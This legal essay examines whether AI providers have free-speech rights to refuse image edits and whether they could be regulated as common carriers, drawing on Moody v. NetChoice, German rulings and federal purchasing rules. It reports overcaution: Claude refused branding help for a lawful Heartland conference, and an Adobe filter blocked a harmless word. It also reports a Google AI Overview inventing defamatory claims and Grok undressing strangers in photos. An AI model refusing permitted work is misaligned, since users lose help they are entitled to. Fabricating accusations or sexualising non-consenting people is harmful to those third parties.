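*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) concerned a federal law that cut off funding to universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. An association of law schools objected because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. The justices unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it governed what the schools did, such as lending a room to a recruiter, rather than what they said. They added that students could tell a school's opinions from a recruiter's, and that the schools remained free to protest.

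An image model resembles the shopping centre in *PruneYard* in that millions of strangers use it for their own purposes. Few people who saw a picture with a lengthened skirt would conclude that the provider favoured long skirts, and the provider could label the picture to make this clear. But the model produces the new skirt, whereas the shopping centre's owner didn't write the students' petition. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the most recent major case, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), discusses *PruneYard* as a limit on hosts' speech rights.

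### What *Moody v. NetChoice* decided

Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large internet platforms moderate their users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws as a whole rather than particular uses of them. To win such a challenge under the First Amendment, it had to show that a law's unconstitutional applications were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, although the laws might also have covered services such as direct messaging. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices therefore agreed to set aside both lower-court rulings and send the cases back, without upholding or striking down either law.

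Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how the lower courts should apply the First Amendment. Under her test, an order to carry somebody else's views raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if", the party is engaged in expression of its own that the order would alter or disrupt. This accounts for both lines of cases, because the newspaper and the parade met that condition and the shopping centre and the law schools didn't.

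Kagan concluded that Facebook and YouTube pass this test too when they curate their main feeds. They rank, label and remove posts under published standards, producing a distinctive compilation. It doesn't matter that they carry most of what people submit. A state also may not interfere merely because it thinks the mix of opinions is unfair. The U.S. Supreme Court said it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". Six justices supported Kagan's account of the precedents, and five supported her conclusion that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to those feeds.

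The authority of this reasoning is disputed. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, dismissed much of it as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that weren't needed to decide the case, according to National Review's *Supreme Court's Ruling on Facial Challenges in NetChoice Cases*. Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, accepts that the ruling didn't strictly depend on these passages, but points out that a majority wrote them specifically to direct the lower courts (Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*). Lower courts would be unwise to ignore such guidance.

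The majority also left several matters open. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the majority analysed only the two main feeds and no other functions, such as messaging or event pages. The majority also expressly set aside algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" (quoted in JD Supra's *Online Speech Showdown*), which give people more of whatever they seem to like and apply no standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a separate opinion whether, if a platform uses a large language model to decide which posts are hateful, "a human being with First Amendment rights" has "made an inherently expressive choice".

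*Moody* applies less well to an image editor than to a feed. Facebook arranges many people's posts into a feed for an audience, while an editing tool returns one altered picture to the person who asked for it. Grok's edits on X are an exception because Grok posted them publicly. For private edits, a provider has to argue either under *Moody* that its model as a whole is an expressive product, or under *303 Creative* that each edit is the provider's own speech.

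### Whose speech an edit is

An edited picture could be the speech of the user, the provider, both or neither. Whose speech it is affects who can object when a government intervenes.

| Whose speech the edit is | If a law forbids the edit | If a law requires the provider to make it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | The user can object | The provider resembles the shopping centre, so its objection is weak |
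| The provider's | The provider can object, and perhaps people who want to see the picture | The provider can object, as Smith did |
| Both | Both can object | The provider can object |
| Neither | Nobody has a speech objection to a ban on making it, though people may object to a ban on publishing it | The provider has no speech objection |

Barthold argues that a model's output is the provider's speech because the company selects the training data, sets the goals of training and designs the guardrails, decisions he considers as editorial as a newspaper's. As evidence he cites the public anger over Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures in 2024. People blamed Google, he says, because they understood that Google controlled what the system expressed. This evidence is only partly convincing, because Google said the errors were unintended. The episode shows that a provider influences the pictures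 its model makes, but also that a picture can express something the provider never meant.

Barthold also rejects Barrett's suggestion that protection might depend on a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock didn't know where every drop of paint would land, and no librarian knows every opinion in a large library, yet the First Amendment protects both. In Barthold's view, a human choice at any point in the process is enough, and courts should then ask only whether the finished product is expressive. He warns that judges would otherwise have to decide whether an editor who acted on a gut feeling, or flipped a coin, had made enough of a choice to deserve protection.

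Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the search for a human speaker is a distraction. He acknowledges that the user, the developer and the platform all help shape an output, but says courts have never required a human author at the moment of speech. His main example is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court protected violent video games even though the player determines what happens on screen. He also points out that courts have protected computer code and the wearing of armbands, and says it would be strange to exclude actual words. But the comparison with video games has a weakness, because people write a game's characters, scenes and dialogue in advance, while a provider may never have imagined the picture its model produces.

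Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison reach the opposite conclusion in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025). They argue that speech requires an intention to communicate, and that a model's outputs aren't speech because the model predicts likely continuations of its input without intending anything. They add that no binding American precedent protects anything made without significant, intentional human involvement. They cite, among other cases, a 1983 appeal in which the judges declined to consider the free-speech rights of Blackie, a "talking" cat, partly because he wasn't a person.

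Their claim is limited to general-purpose models, and they accept that an output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce that particular message. They also worry that broad speech protection could obstruct consumer protection and other regulation. That worry is a reason to want a narrow rule, but it can't establish whether an output is speech.

For edits, the argument about intention overlooks the most obvious source of intention, the user. A man who asks a model to remove his tattoos from a photograph has decided what the picture should show, and he is using the model as a tool, much like a camera. The edit is mainly his speech. The provider contributes more if he asks for a "wholesome" version and the model chooses to show him smiling in a garden. It contributes still more when a user supplies only the thesis of an essay on eating meat and the model finds the arguments.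 Those last two edits might plausibly be the speech of both user and provider, although the provider still has no opinion about meat that it wants to convey.

Another argument for protecting AI output doesn't depend on identifying a speaker. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that an AI system has no free-speech rights of its own, but that people who want to read or see its output do. Barthold considers this the strongest ground for protection. He relies on cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made an American send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from China. Barthold concedes that humans wrote the propaganda, but says the reader's freedom to judge it is what matters. Atkinson and colleagues reply that if an output isn't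 speech, people have at most a weak right to receive it.

Listeners' rights give little support to a provider that wants to refuse an edit. They protect users from a government that bans an edit, but when a provider refuses one, the user goes without it, and a law requiring the provider to make it would give users more to see. Barthold would still oppose such a law because he thinks the state should not engineer the mix of available opinions. That objection depends on the limits of government power and the provider's own rights, not on what the listener wants. The case for a right to refuse therefore has to rest on editorial control, which is harder to argue for an edit than for a chatbot's answer.

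### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later rulings

A federal court in Florida considered whether AI output is speech in a lawsuit against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot on its platform. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

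As Lyons notes, Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and she let the company assert its users' right to receive information. She drew on Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody* and doubted that the chatbot's words reflected a human's expressive choice. The parties settled before she or a higher court finally decided the question. *Garcia* is therefore weak support for either side, and it concerned liability for what a chatbot had written, not a provider's freedom to decline a request.

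Other judges have taken up Barrett's question in disputes over social media. Barthold cites a 2025 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, in a case between NetChoice and California, and another by a North Carolina court in a case against TikTok. He thinks these judges have treated Barrett's question as a conclusion.

The Seventh Circuit's *Anderegg* ruling of August 2026 concerned AI-generated pictures, but it followed precedents based as much on the privacy of the home as on free speech, so it gives users some protection but has little bearing on the provider's rights. Grok's maker raises those rights more directly in its lawsuit against Minnesota's nudification law, but that law forbids edits. Even if the company wins, a state might still be able to require providers to make edits.

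### The written rule and the single refusal

A rule written by a provider's staff, such as "no pictures that promote hatred", has a better claim to be editorial than the refusal its system produces for a particular request. People discussed the rule, chose its wording and can give reasons for it, much as an editor can explain why a newspaper doesn't print anonymous accusations. *Moody* supports this view. *In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, stresses that Kagan found expressive choices where platforms "use their Standards and Guidelines" to decide what a feed will display, and reads the opinion as protecting little beyond the enforcement of such guidelines.

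If a provider's written rule is protected, a refusal that correctly applies it can be protected too. A newspaper keeps its rights when a junior employee or a piece of software sorts letters according to the editor's instructions. A refusal is less closely tied to the provider's editorial judgment when the model has learned from examples what to refuse and no written rule covers the case. A mistaken refusal may not reflect that judgment at all. For instance, the word "overlooking" made one user's prompt fail at Adobe, and it is hard to believe that anybody there had an editorial objection to the word.

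Barthold would also protect the mistaken refusal, since humans built the filter. He reads *Hurley* as protecting the parade whether or not its organisers excluded anyone. This seems right about the parade as a whole. But Kagan's test is whether an order would alter or disrupt the speaker's own expression, and an order to correct an error wouldn't alter any message that Adobe wanted to convey. Atkinson and colleagues similarly write that merely applying "an insignificant filter" to outputs doesn't turn them into speech. If it did, any company could get full protection for its products by blocking a few words.

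The legal argument for a right to refuse is strongest for the refusals that are hardest to defend as neutral, because the more openly a provider's rule favours one outlook, the more clearly it is editorial. A church design company that refuses to make pictures celebrating casual sex can say what it stands for and show how being forced to make them would distort its message. A provider that refuses only harmful edits is also acting on its values, but a law that forbade only viewpoint discrimination would barely affect its rule, so it would have little to complain about.

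### Owning an edit and disclaiming it

Providers sometimes have an interest in calling an edit their own speech when they are ordered to make it, and the user's speech when it defames somebody. A German case shows how a court may respond.

In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, a summary shown with the search results, began with "Yes", followed by a claim that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to companies it had nothing to do with. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained by letter, email and Google's online form, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

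According to the court, Google argued that these were not its own statements. It said that its search engine automatically displayed other people's information, which it had not adopted as its own, and that users knew they should check the links. Munich's regional court rejected all of this on 28 May 2026 and ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims (LG München I (2026)). The court found that the overview used its own wording and structure and, above all, contained allegations that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also found that only Google could influence the algorithm. It added that if Google were not liable, the victims would have nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the allegations. Each breach of the order could cost Google up to €250,000.

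The court accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave this right little weight because an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anybody's conviction and offering the overviews was mainly a business activity. Security Management (2026) overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found AI statements to have no free-speech protection. Even so, the court treated the overviews as Google's own words when deciding who was responsible for them, without giving them much of the protection that Google's own opinions would receive.

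These two findings are compatible. Under the German rule the court applied, a person who directly causes an unlawful interference can be ordered to stop even if they are not at fault. A company can cause harm with a text it never meant as a statement of belief, just as it can with a faulty machine. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, says the Munich court treated the overview as authorship rather than retrieval. That may go too far, because the court held Google responsible partly on the ground that the text did not express a view Google had formed.

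The law in Germany isn't settled. Vetrugno sees other courts moving in the same direction, including one in Hamburg that applied personality rights to something a chatbot made up, and notes that a related case from Hamm may go to the Federal Court of Justice. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling. Days after that ruling, a Berlin court refused to attribute AI summaries to a search provider in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites.

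American courts have noticed the same tension. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The judges reasoned that if curating a feed is a platform's own expression, as *Moody* indicates, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech, so Section 230 didn't shield the company. A provider that successfully claims editorial discretion may therefore weaken its defence in later lawsuits.

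A provider can claim both a right to choose which edits it allows and limited responsibility for them, if it is precise about what it claims. Publishers have long combined the two. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the newspaper had chosen to run an advertisement containing errors about the police in Alabama. It could be liable to a public official only if it knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court held that a city could not convict a bookseller over an obscene book without showing that he knew its contents. Neither the newspaper nor the bookseller had to endorse every opinion it carried, but both could still be held responsible for what they knew.

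A provider could similarly take responsibility for its rules and for whatever its model adds, while attributing the user's opinion to the user. Suppose a user asks for an essay in defence of eating meat, and the model inserts an invented accusation against a named farmer. The thesis is the user's, but the user didn't supply the accusation and may not notice it, so the Munich court's reasoning about claims found in no source applies well. Likewise, a user who asks for a longer skirt in a picture is responsible for that change, but the provider should answer for a wedding ring that the model added unasked. A provider that knows its system routinely undresses strangers in photos can't shift all the blame to its users, because it chose to keep offering those edits.

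### A right to refuse and a reason to refuse

Even on the broadest reading, these cases establish only that government may not punish a refusal. In *Tornillo*, Chief Justice Warren Burger called a responsible press a desirable goal but wrote that the Constitution does not require one. Barthold thinks the organisers of the parade in *Hurley* were quite possibly bigots, and that this made no difference because the First Amendment "does not require virtue."

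Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that a right can leave a decision to someone who may make it badly. In one of his examples, a man wins a lottery, spends everything on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a desperate charity. He has a right to do this, which means other people shouldn't stop him. But the right doesn't give him a reason to do it or protect him from criticism.

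Suppose a provider makes a picture of one sister at a boardroom table but refuses to make one of the other sister at a stove with her children. Both women are editing photographs of themselves. The second sister asks why, and the provider answers that it has editorial discretion. Even if the provider is right about the law, that doesn't explain why it refused her picture. It can't cite injury, because the picture injures nobody. If it says that it disapproves of the message, it has to defend a rule based on its moral views to a customer who rejects them.

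A provider can also promise not to use the right in this way without giving it up. *Hurley* and *Moody* both indicate that an organisation which accepts nearly everything may still reject what it most dislikes, so a provider doesn't lose its editorial discretion by adopting a harm-only rule. However, some lawyers think that a business which offers to serve everyone may take on a duty to do so, as a telephone company does.

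## The argument that providers are common carriers

A telephone company can't cut off callers because it dislikes what they say. American law treats it as a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone on equal terms. If the provider of an image model were also a common carrier, it would lose much of its freedom to refuse edits, and neutrality would be a legal requirement.

Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, traces the common carrier's duty to medieval English law, which required tradesmen in a "common calling" to serve the public without discrimination. The rule presumably covered tailors who lengthened skirts, but well before the American Revolution, judges had narrowed it to businesses connected with transport and travel, such as carriers, innkeepers and warehouse keepers. Congress extended it to railways in 1887 and to telephone companies in 1910.

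### From Justice Thomas to Texas and Florida

American conservatives revived the idea after Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. That April, the Supreme Court dismissed *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*, a case about Trump's blocking of Twitter users, because he was no longer president. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a separate opinion. Reid (2024) recounts in *Uncommon Carriage* that Thomas contrasted Trump, who had blocked several people from interacting with his messages, with Twitter, which had barred all its users from doing so. Thomas saw a clear historical precedent for regulating communications networks as common carriers, and repeatedly cited an article by the law professor Adam Candeub.

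Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, made a more cautious version of the argument the same year in *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?* He worried that a few companies could turn economic power into political power. He thought a state could plausibly forbid them from discriminating by viewpoint when deciding which posts to host, but that they kept a First Amendment right to choose which posts to recommend.

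In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws limiting how social media platforms moderate content. According to The Texas Tribune (2024), Republican leaders in Texas championed House Bill 20 (HB 20) to combat what they saw as bias against conservatives on social media. Bhagwat considers the evidence of such bias weak. HB 20 forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to "censor" people because of their viewpoint or the viewpoint they express in a post. Censoring includes removing a post, banning its author and showing the post to fewer people. Platforms may still remove unlawful material, incitement to crime and certain threats of violence. Florida's SB 7072 instead protects particular speakers. It prohibits platforms from banning candidates for office and from restricting a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes.

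Neither legislature had image editors in mind. HB 20 covers services on which users communicate with each other, which seems to exclude a tool that returns an altered photograph to the person who asked for it. Grok's public replies on X come closest to being covered, but a court would still have to accept that declining to make a picture "censors" the person who wanted it. The more important question is whether a legislature could use the same reasoning to justify a future law regulating AI model providers.

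### Which businesses are common carriers

Reid, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks people conflate three questions when they use the phrase "common carriage": which businesses are carriers, what duties they owe, and what the First Amendment allows the state to demand of them. He doubts there is a coherent body of law on any of these, and argues that calling a firm a common carrier generally does little more than declare an intention to regulate it. Judges nevertheless repeatedly use a few tests.

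The vaguest test is whether a business is "affected with the public interest". The Supreme Court relied on this phrase in the 1870s to uphold price limits on grain elevators but, as Bhagwat notes, has recognised since 1934 that it doesn't identify any category of business. The test is broad enough to cover a bakery as well as an image model. A narrower test is whether the firm belongs to the transport or communications industry. That doesn't settle much either, because courts have refused to treat broadcasters and cable companies as common carriers, while inns, which belong to neither industry, have always counted.

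Market power is less closely tied to common carriage than people tend to assume. Bhagwat, following the law professor Christopher Yoo, points out that Standard Oil had a monopoly but was not a common carrier, while an inn was one even in a city full of inns. HB 20 still describes the largest platforms as common carriers "by virtue of their market dominance". Bhagwat replies that even Facebook, with almost two billion daily users, competes with several other very large platforms, and that Trump started his own platform after Twitter expelled him.

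A user whose edit fails can find an alternative more easily than Trump could. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Adobe and the maker of Grok all offer tools that alter pictures. People stay on a social network partly because their friends are there, but the number of people using an image editor doesn't affect how an edited photograph looks. Users are even less dependent on a provider if they can download an open-weight model, the kind DignifAI's instructions relied on. These models require a suitable computer and some patience, and they tend to lag behind the best commercial ones. If all the large companies refused the same edits, the test would carry more weight for people who can't run a model themselves.

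The most widely accepted test for a common carrier is whether a business holds itself out as serving everybody. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. adopted this test in two 1976 telecommunications cases and added that customers must choose the content the carrier transmits. Bhagwat thinks this second condition is essential, since Walmart also serves the general public and nobody calls it a common carrier.

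Judges disagree about whether a company with published rules holds itself out to everybody. In the Texas case, Judge Andrew Oldham thought social media platforms did, because they offered every user the same terms. The appeals court in the Florida case thought they did not, because the terms allow a platform to decide case by case which messages to publish. An AI provider could cite the Florida court, since anyone can open an account, but only by accepting a usage policy that excludes some requests.

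Reid finds this circular. If a firm that discriminates isn't holding itself out to everybody, it isn't a common carrier, and the rule against discrimination doesn't apply to it. A telephone company could then escape its duties by publishing a list of forbidden topics. The same problem arose over the federal "net neutrality" rules of 2015, which stopped internet service providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. One judge who upheld the rules thought they didn't apply to a provider that clearly advertised a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, objected that on this reading the rules amounted to a "simple prohibition against false advertising".

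Whether a provider's published rules are compatible with common carriage also depends on their content. In October 2026 Anthropic adopted a usage policy aimed at people who repeatedly abuse its chatbot, as Kimmins (2026) reported in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*. Railways have always been able to eject disorderly passengers, so a provider can enforce such a rule and still serve all comers. A rule against pictures that promote traditional gender roles is incompatible with serving all comers because it excludes customers for what they want to express.

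Published rules are therefore a weaker answer to the common-carrier argument than they first appear. A better answer is that an image model generates content rather than carrying it. A telephone company delivers the caller's words unchanged to a person the caller has chosen. An image model takes a user's photograph and written request, generates details such as a hem, a fold of cloth and a shadow, and returns the result to the same user. Some edits, such as cropping, leave the user's content almost intact, and a provider that refused to crop photographs of political rallies would have little claim to be composing anything. But hardly any of the disputed edits are like cropping.

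The last test is whether the business has received special favours from the state. Railways could take private land, and telephone companies often had legal monopolies. Candeub sees a modern equivalent in Section 230's liability shield, and argues that platforms owe neutrality in return. Bhagwat calls this bargain incoherent, because Section 230 also protects platforms that remove offensive material in good faith, and a duty to carry everything would prevent such removals. The argument is even weaker for AI providers, since Section 230 may not cover what their models generate.

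### What a carrier would have to do

Bhagwat describes common carriage as a duty to carry all legal content, and predicts that it would flood social media feeds with pornography, hate speech and terrorist propaganda. This objection would be much weaker if a court or legislature classified the provider of an image editor as a carrier, because a picture that only its requester sees doesn't appear in anyone's feed.

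A duty to make every lawful edit is the same as the lawful-use rule, and it poses a greater risk to strangers who appear in users' photographs. In many places, it would have required Grok's maker to edit photographs to put strangers in bikinis. It would also require providers to lengthen a stranger's skirt on request. A provider could refuse a cruel edit only if the law forbade it.

HB 20 is milder, because it bans only viewpoint discrimination. Under a similar law, a provider could keep a consent rule or a harm-only rule, but would have to drop any rule that fails the matched-pair test. Such rules probably include Anthropic's clause on body weight and any exception that allows swastikas only on anti-fascist posters.

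Enforcement would be harder than it is for telephones. A call either connects or it doesn't, but a model can comply with a request for an essay defending meat-eating by producing a weak one. To detect this, a government regulator would have to judge the quality of arguments on both sides of a moral dispute, which fits poorly with the aim of neutrality.

Someone would also have to be liable for harm caused by the edits. Telephone companies generally aren't liable for what callers say, and a provider forced to make an edit could fairly ask for the same protection. With that protection, a woman harmed by the edit could sue only the user, and she may not be able to find them. The Munich court that held Google responsible for its AI summaries wanted to avoid a similar gap in liability.

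### What the First Amendment allows

The two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the state laws. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, ruled in 2022 that SB 7072's restrictions on moderation were probably unconstitutional. It found that platforms exercise "inherently expressive editorial judgment" and therefore aren't common carriers. It added that a state can't make them common carriers by statute unless the statute survives First Amendment scrutiny.

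A federal trial judge blocked the Texas law on 1 December 2021. The judge found, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, that it restricted platforms' editorial discretion and burdened them with disclosure requirements. According to the Reporters Committee's *NetChoice v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit let the law take effect with a one-sentence order on 11 May 2022, and the Supreme Court put it on hold again 20 days later. That September the Fifth Circuit upheld the whole law by two votes to one.

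In his opinion for the Fifth Circuit, Oldham traced the regulation of carriers from ferries through railways and telegraphs to telephones, and concluded that this history reinforced the case for the law. He mocked the idea that with social media the technology had become "finally so complicated" that government could no longer forbid discrimination. But the court didn't adopt the common carrier theory, even in this ruling, which is the most favourable to it. Reid notes that Oldham wrote the discussion of common carriage only for himself. Judge Edith Jones, who otherwise agreed with him, thought it unnecessary, and the third judge disagreed with it.

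In *Moody* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both appeals court rulings while indicating that platforms' main feeds are protected expression. The majority didn't directly discuss common carriage, but Bhagwat reads its recognition of editorial rights as an implicit rejection of the theory, at least for feeds.

HB 20's fate was still undecided when its challengers filed an amended complaint in August 2025. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues there that the whole law is invalid because it mainly regulates the feeds discussed in *Moody* (CCIA 2025). The trial court could take a long time to decide, because *Moody* requires a detailed examination of the facts. In a case about a Mississippi internet law, the Fifth Circuit (2025) set aside an injunction because the trial judge hadn't examined the facts in enough detail.

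The common-carrier label matters less for an image editor than these disputes suggest. Cable companies aren't common carriers, yet the Supreme Court let Congress make them carry local channels. A state that wanted to require neutral edits could instead argue that an edit is mainly the user's speech, which would make the provider more like the shopping centre in *PruneYard*. Volokh's distinction gives this argument only limited support, because he was defending a duty to host what users had already written, and making a picture for someone goes further than hosting it.

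### Duties on clouds, models and app stores

Some lawyers would instead apply carrier rules to the infrastructure beneath platforms. Reid quotes James Speta, a law professor who wants to target "the infrastructure that enables platforms to be built and to reach consumers". This follows the design of the internet, where networks carry data for any application and anyone can build a selective service on top of them.

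Cloud computing is the clearest candidate for a common-carrier duty in AI. A company that rents processors to a maker of church design tools doesn't create the church's pictures, so requiring it to rent on equal terms resembles traditional common carriage. The requirement would also protect the diversity of AI providers, which makes any one provider's refusals tolerable.

Equal access to models is less useful than it sounds. If a provider had to sell API access to the church firm on the same terms as everybody else, the model could still refuse to make the firm's pictures, because it would have learned its refusals in training. A downloadable model solves this problem better, because the firm can retrain it.

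App stores are another kind of bottleneck because Apple and Google decide which apps most people can easily install on their phones. The EU's Digital Markets Act (2022) already requires the companies it designates as gatekeepers to give businesses access to their app stores on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A similar duty not to discriminate by viewpoint would stop a store from removing a photo editor because its makers favour modest dress. The store could still remove an app that undresses strangers in photos, because it would be objecting to what the app does to those people. I find this the most attractive of the narrower duties because it leaves every provider free to choose which edits it allows and gives users other providers to turn to.

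### Public accommodation law

A provider may also owe duties under public accommodation law, which covers businesses open to the public. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits hotels, restaurants, theatres and similar places from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin. Many state laws protect more groups and cover more businesses. American courts have disagreed about whether such laws cover businesses that exist only online.

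These laws protect people rather than messages. The UK Supreme Court explained the difference in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018). Gareth Lee had ordered a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" from a Belfast bakery, and its Christian owners declined to make it. The judges found no discrimination based on sexual orientation, because the bakery would have refused to make the same cake for a straight customer. Northern Irish law also protects political opinion, and the judges acknowledged that an opinion is harder to separate from a message that expresses it. They still ruled for the bakery, because they wouldn't read the law as forcing the owners to express a view they profoundly disagreed with.

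By this reasoning, a provider may refuse to make a picture of a mother at a stove with a caption saying she belongs there, as long as it refuses all customers, whatever their faith. But it may not add headscarves for a fashion magazine while refusing to add them for Muslim customers. Refusing to add headscarves for all customers is harder to classify. Justice Scalia wrote that a tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews, and a ban on headscarf edits would similarly fall almost entirely on one group.

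The duties have different consequences for that captioned picture and for DignifAI's edit of a stranger.

| Duty | A woman's own photograph, edited to show her at a stove | A stranger's photograph, edited to lengthen her skirt |
|---|---|---|
| Make every lawful edit | The provider must make it | The provider must make it wherever it is lawful |
| No discrimination by viewpoint | The provider must make it if it would make the boardroom version | The provider may refuse under a consent rule |
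| Equal access to clouds and app stores | The provider may refuse, but a rival can offer it | The provider may refuse, but a rival can offer it |
| Public accommodation law | The provider may refuse, unless it refuses because of who she is | The provider may refuse, unless it refuses because of who the user is |

### The Heartland Institute's complaint

Kendal (2026) applied the common-carrier argument directly to AI companies in *Claude shows the future*, a June column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media. He complained that they can deny tools to "lawful groups with disfavored views". His example was a request to Claude for branding ideas for climate-conferences.com, a Heartland Institute website. By his account, Claude declined, citing the "downstream effect" of helping, and invited him to clarify. Kendal compared AI providers with power companies and argued that industry leaders themselves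 expect the technology to define the future economy.

Kendal is an interested party. The author's note to his column, *The next fight over freedom will run through AI models*, identifies him as director of Heartland's Emerging Issues Center, so the column also gives the group's side of the story. Heartland is a libertarian organisation, and according to PBS's *In Shift, Key Climate Denialist Group Heartland Institute Pivots to Policy* (2018), few have "worked harder to instill doubt" about climate science. Scientists still dispute claims made at climate sceptics' conferences. In April 2026, a post filed under RealClimate's *Heartland Institute* heading accused one such gathering in Washington of confirmation bias and of repeating a decade-old error about albedo, the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects.

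Anthropic doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the exchange, so its position has to be inferred from its rules and conduct. Its rules permit honest campaigning, though its filters block some requests that the rules allow. The company is seeking charities and similar organisations as customers, and its *Claude for Nonprofits* advertises discounts of up to 75% for them. *Anthropic Crowdsourced Ethics Feedback at a Far-Right London Confab* (Santarsiero, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee attended a conservative conference in the same month as Kendal's column, to look for "moral voices" for future models. None of this explains the refusal, but it makes a company policy of shutting out conservatives less likely.

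Inconsistency is another plausible explanation for the refusal. Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI* describes a separate test in which Claude, through its API, refused to answer a question about a common climate myth, although the same model gave different answers elsewhere. The refusal favoured one side if Claude would have helped climate activists with an equivalent conference, but we can't tell from one refused request whether it would have.

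On Kendal's account of the facts, Claude's refusal is hard to defend. The best defence is that helping to promote a conference also helps to spread any falsehoods its speakers tell. A provider can decline to write false statements without discriminating by viewpoint, if it holds everyone to the same standard of accuracy. But a name or slogan for a lawful meeting needn't make any claim about the climate, and it harms no identifiable person.

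Claude turned down one request and asked for more information, which doesn't mean that Anthropic denied Heartland access to AI. Heartland could have tried another model or hired a copywriter. The comparison with a power company is also unconvincing. A power company supplies the same current to every building and often has no local competitor, whereas Kendal wanted Claude to think up something new. Advertising agencies do that kind of work, and the law generally lets them turn down campaigns they dislike.

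Some Democrats share conservatives' worry about private gatekeepers. Reid recalls that in 2022 Democrats in the US Senate accused the streaming service Hulu of "outrageous political censorship" for rejecting their advertisements on abortion and gun safety. A provider could answer both parties by promising to help promote any lawful event, while still declining to write false claims for the event's programme. It would then have to help with events that its staff find much more objectionable than a meeting of climate sceptics.

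## Government pressure on providers to be neutral

A government can press AI providers to be even-handed without turning them into common carriers. It can stop buying models it considers slanted, sue companies for hiding the slant from their customers, or order audits. Officials can also send threatening letters to get companies to give in. American politicians have tried or proposed each of these methods since 2025.

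### Federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and it must be a neutral tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An agency's model could therefore still rewrite an essay to defend eating meat if the user asked it to.

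Two of the order's examples concern images. One is evidently the Gemini episode of 2024. In the other, an unnamed model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Those requests are very close to a matched pair, and if the account is right, the model failed the test. The order's own wording isn't neutral either. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) points out that the order lists ideas the administration dislikes, including critical race theory and "systemic racism". The order has no matching list of ideas from the right.

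In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Vendors would have to supply documents such as their acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that loses a contract for non-compliance can be liable for the cost of removing its model. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a further clause that would have stopped a contractor's model from refusing government work on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. This clause was closer to a lawful-use rule for one customer than to a demand for neutrality.

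The government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, because a buyer must choose and any choice favours some features over others. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) the Supreme Court let the government bar clinics from using federal family-planning money to counsel patients about abortion. It reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. An army that commissions recruiting posters may likewise insist on a model that will draw soldiers. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the order may be permissible for models the government buys.

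The government may not use a purchase to control what the seller says outside it. Congress once required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Court struck down that requirement for American groups because it controlled what they said outside the funded programme. The Court had also held in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their work over their opinions. That case involved Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and had criticised its commissioners in print.

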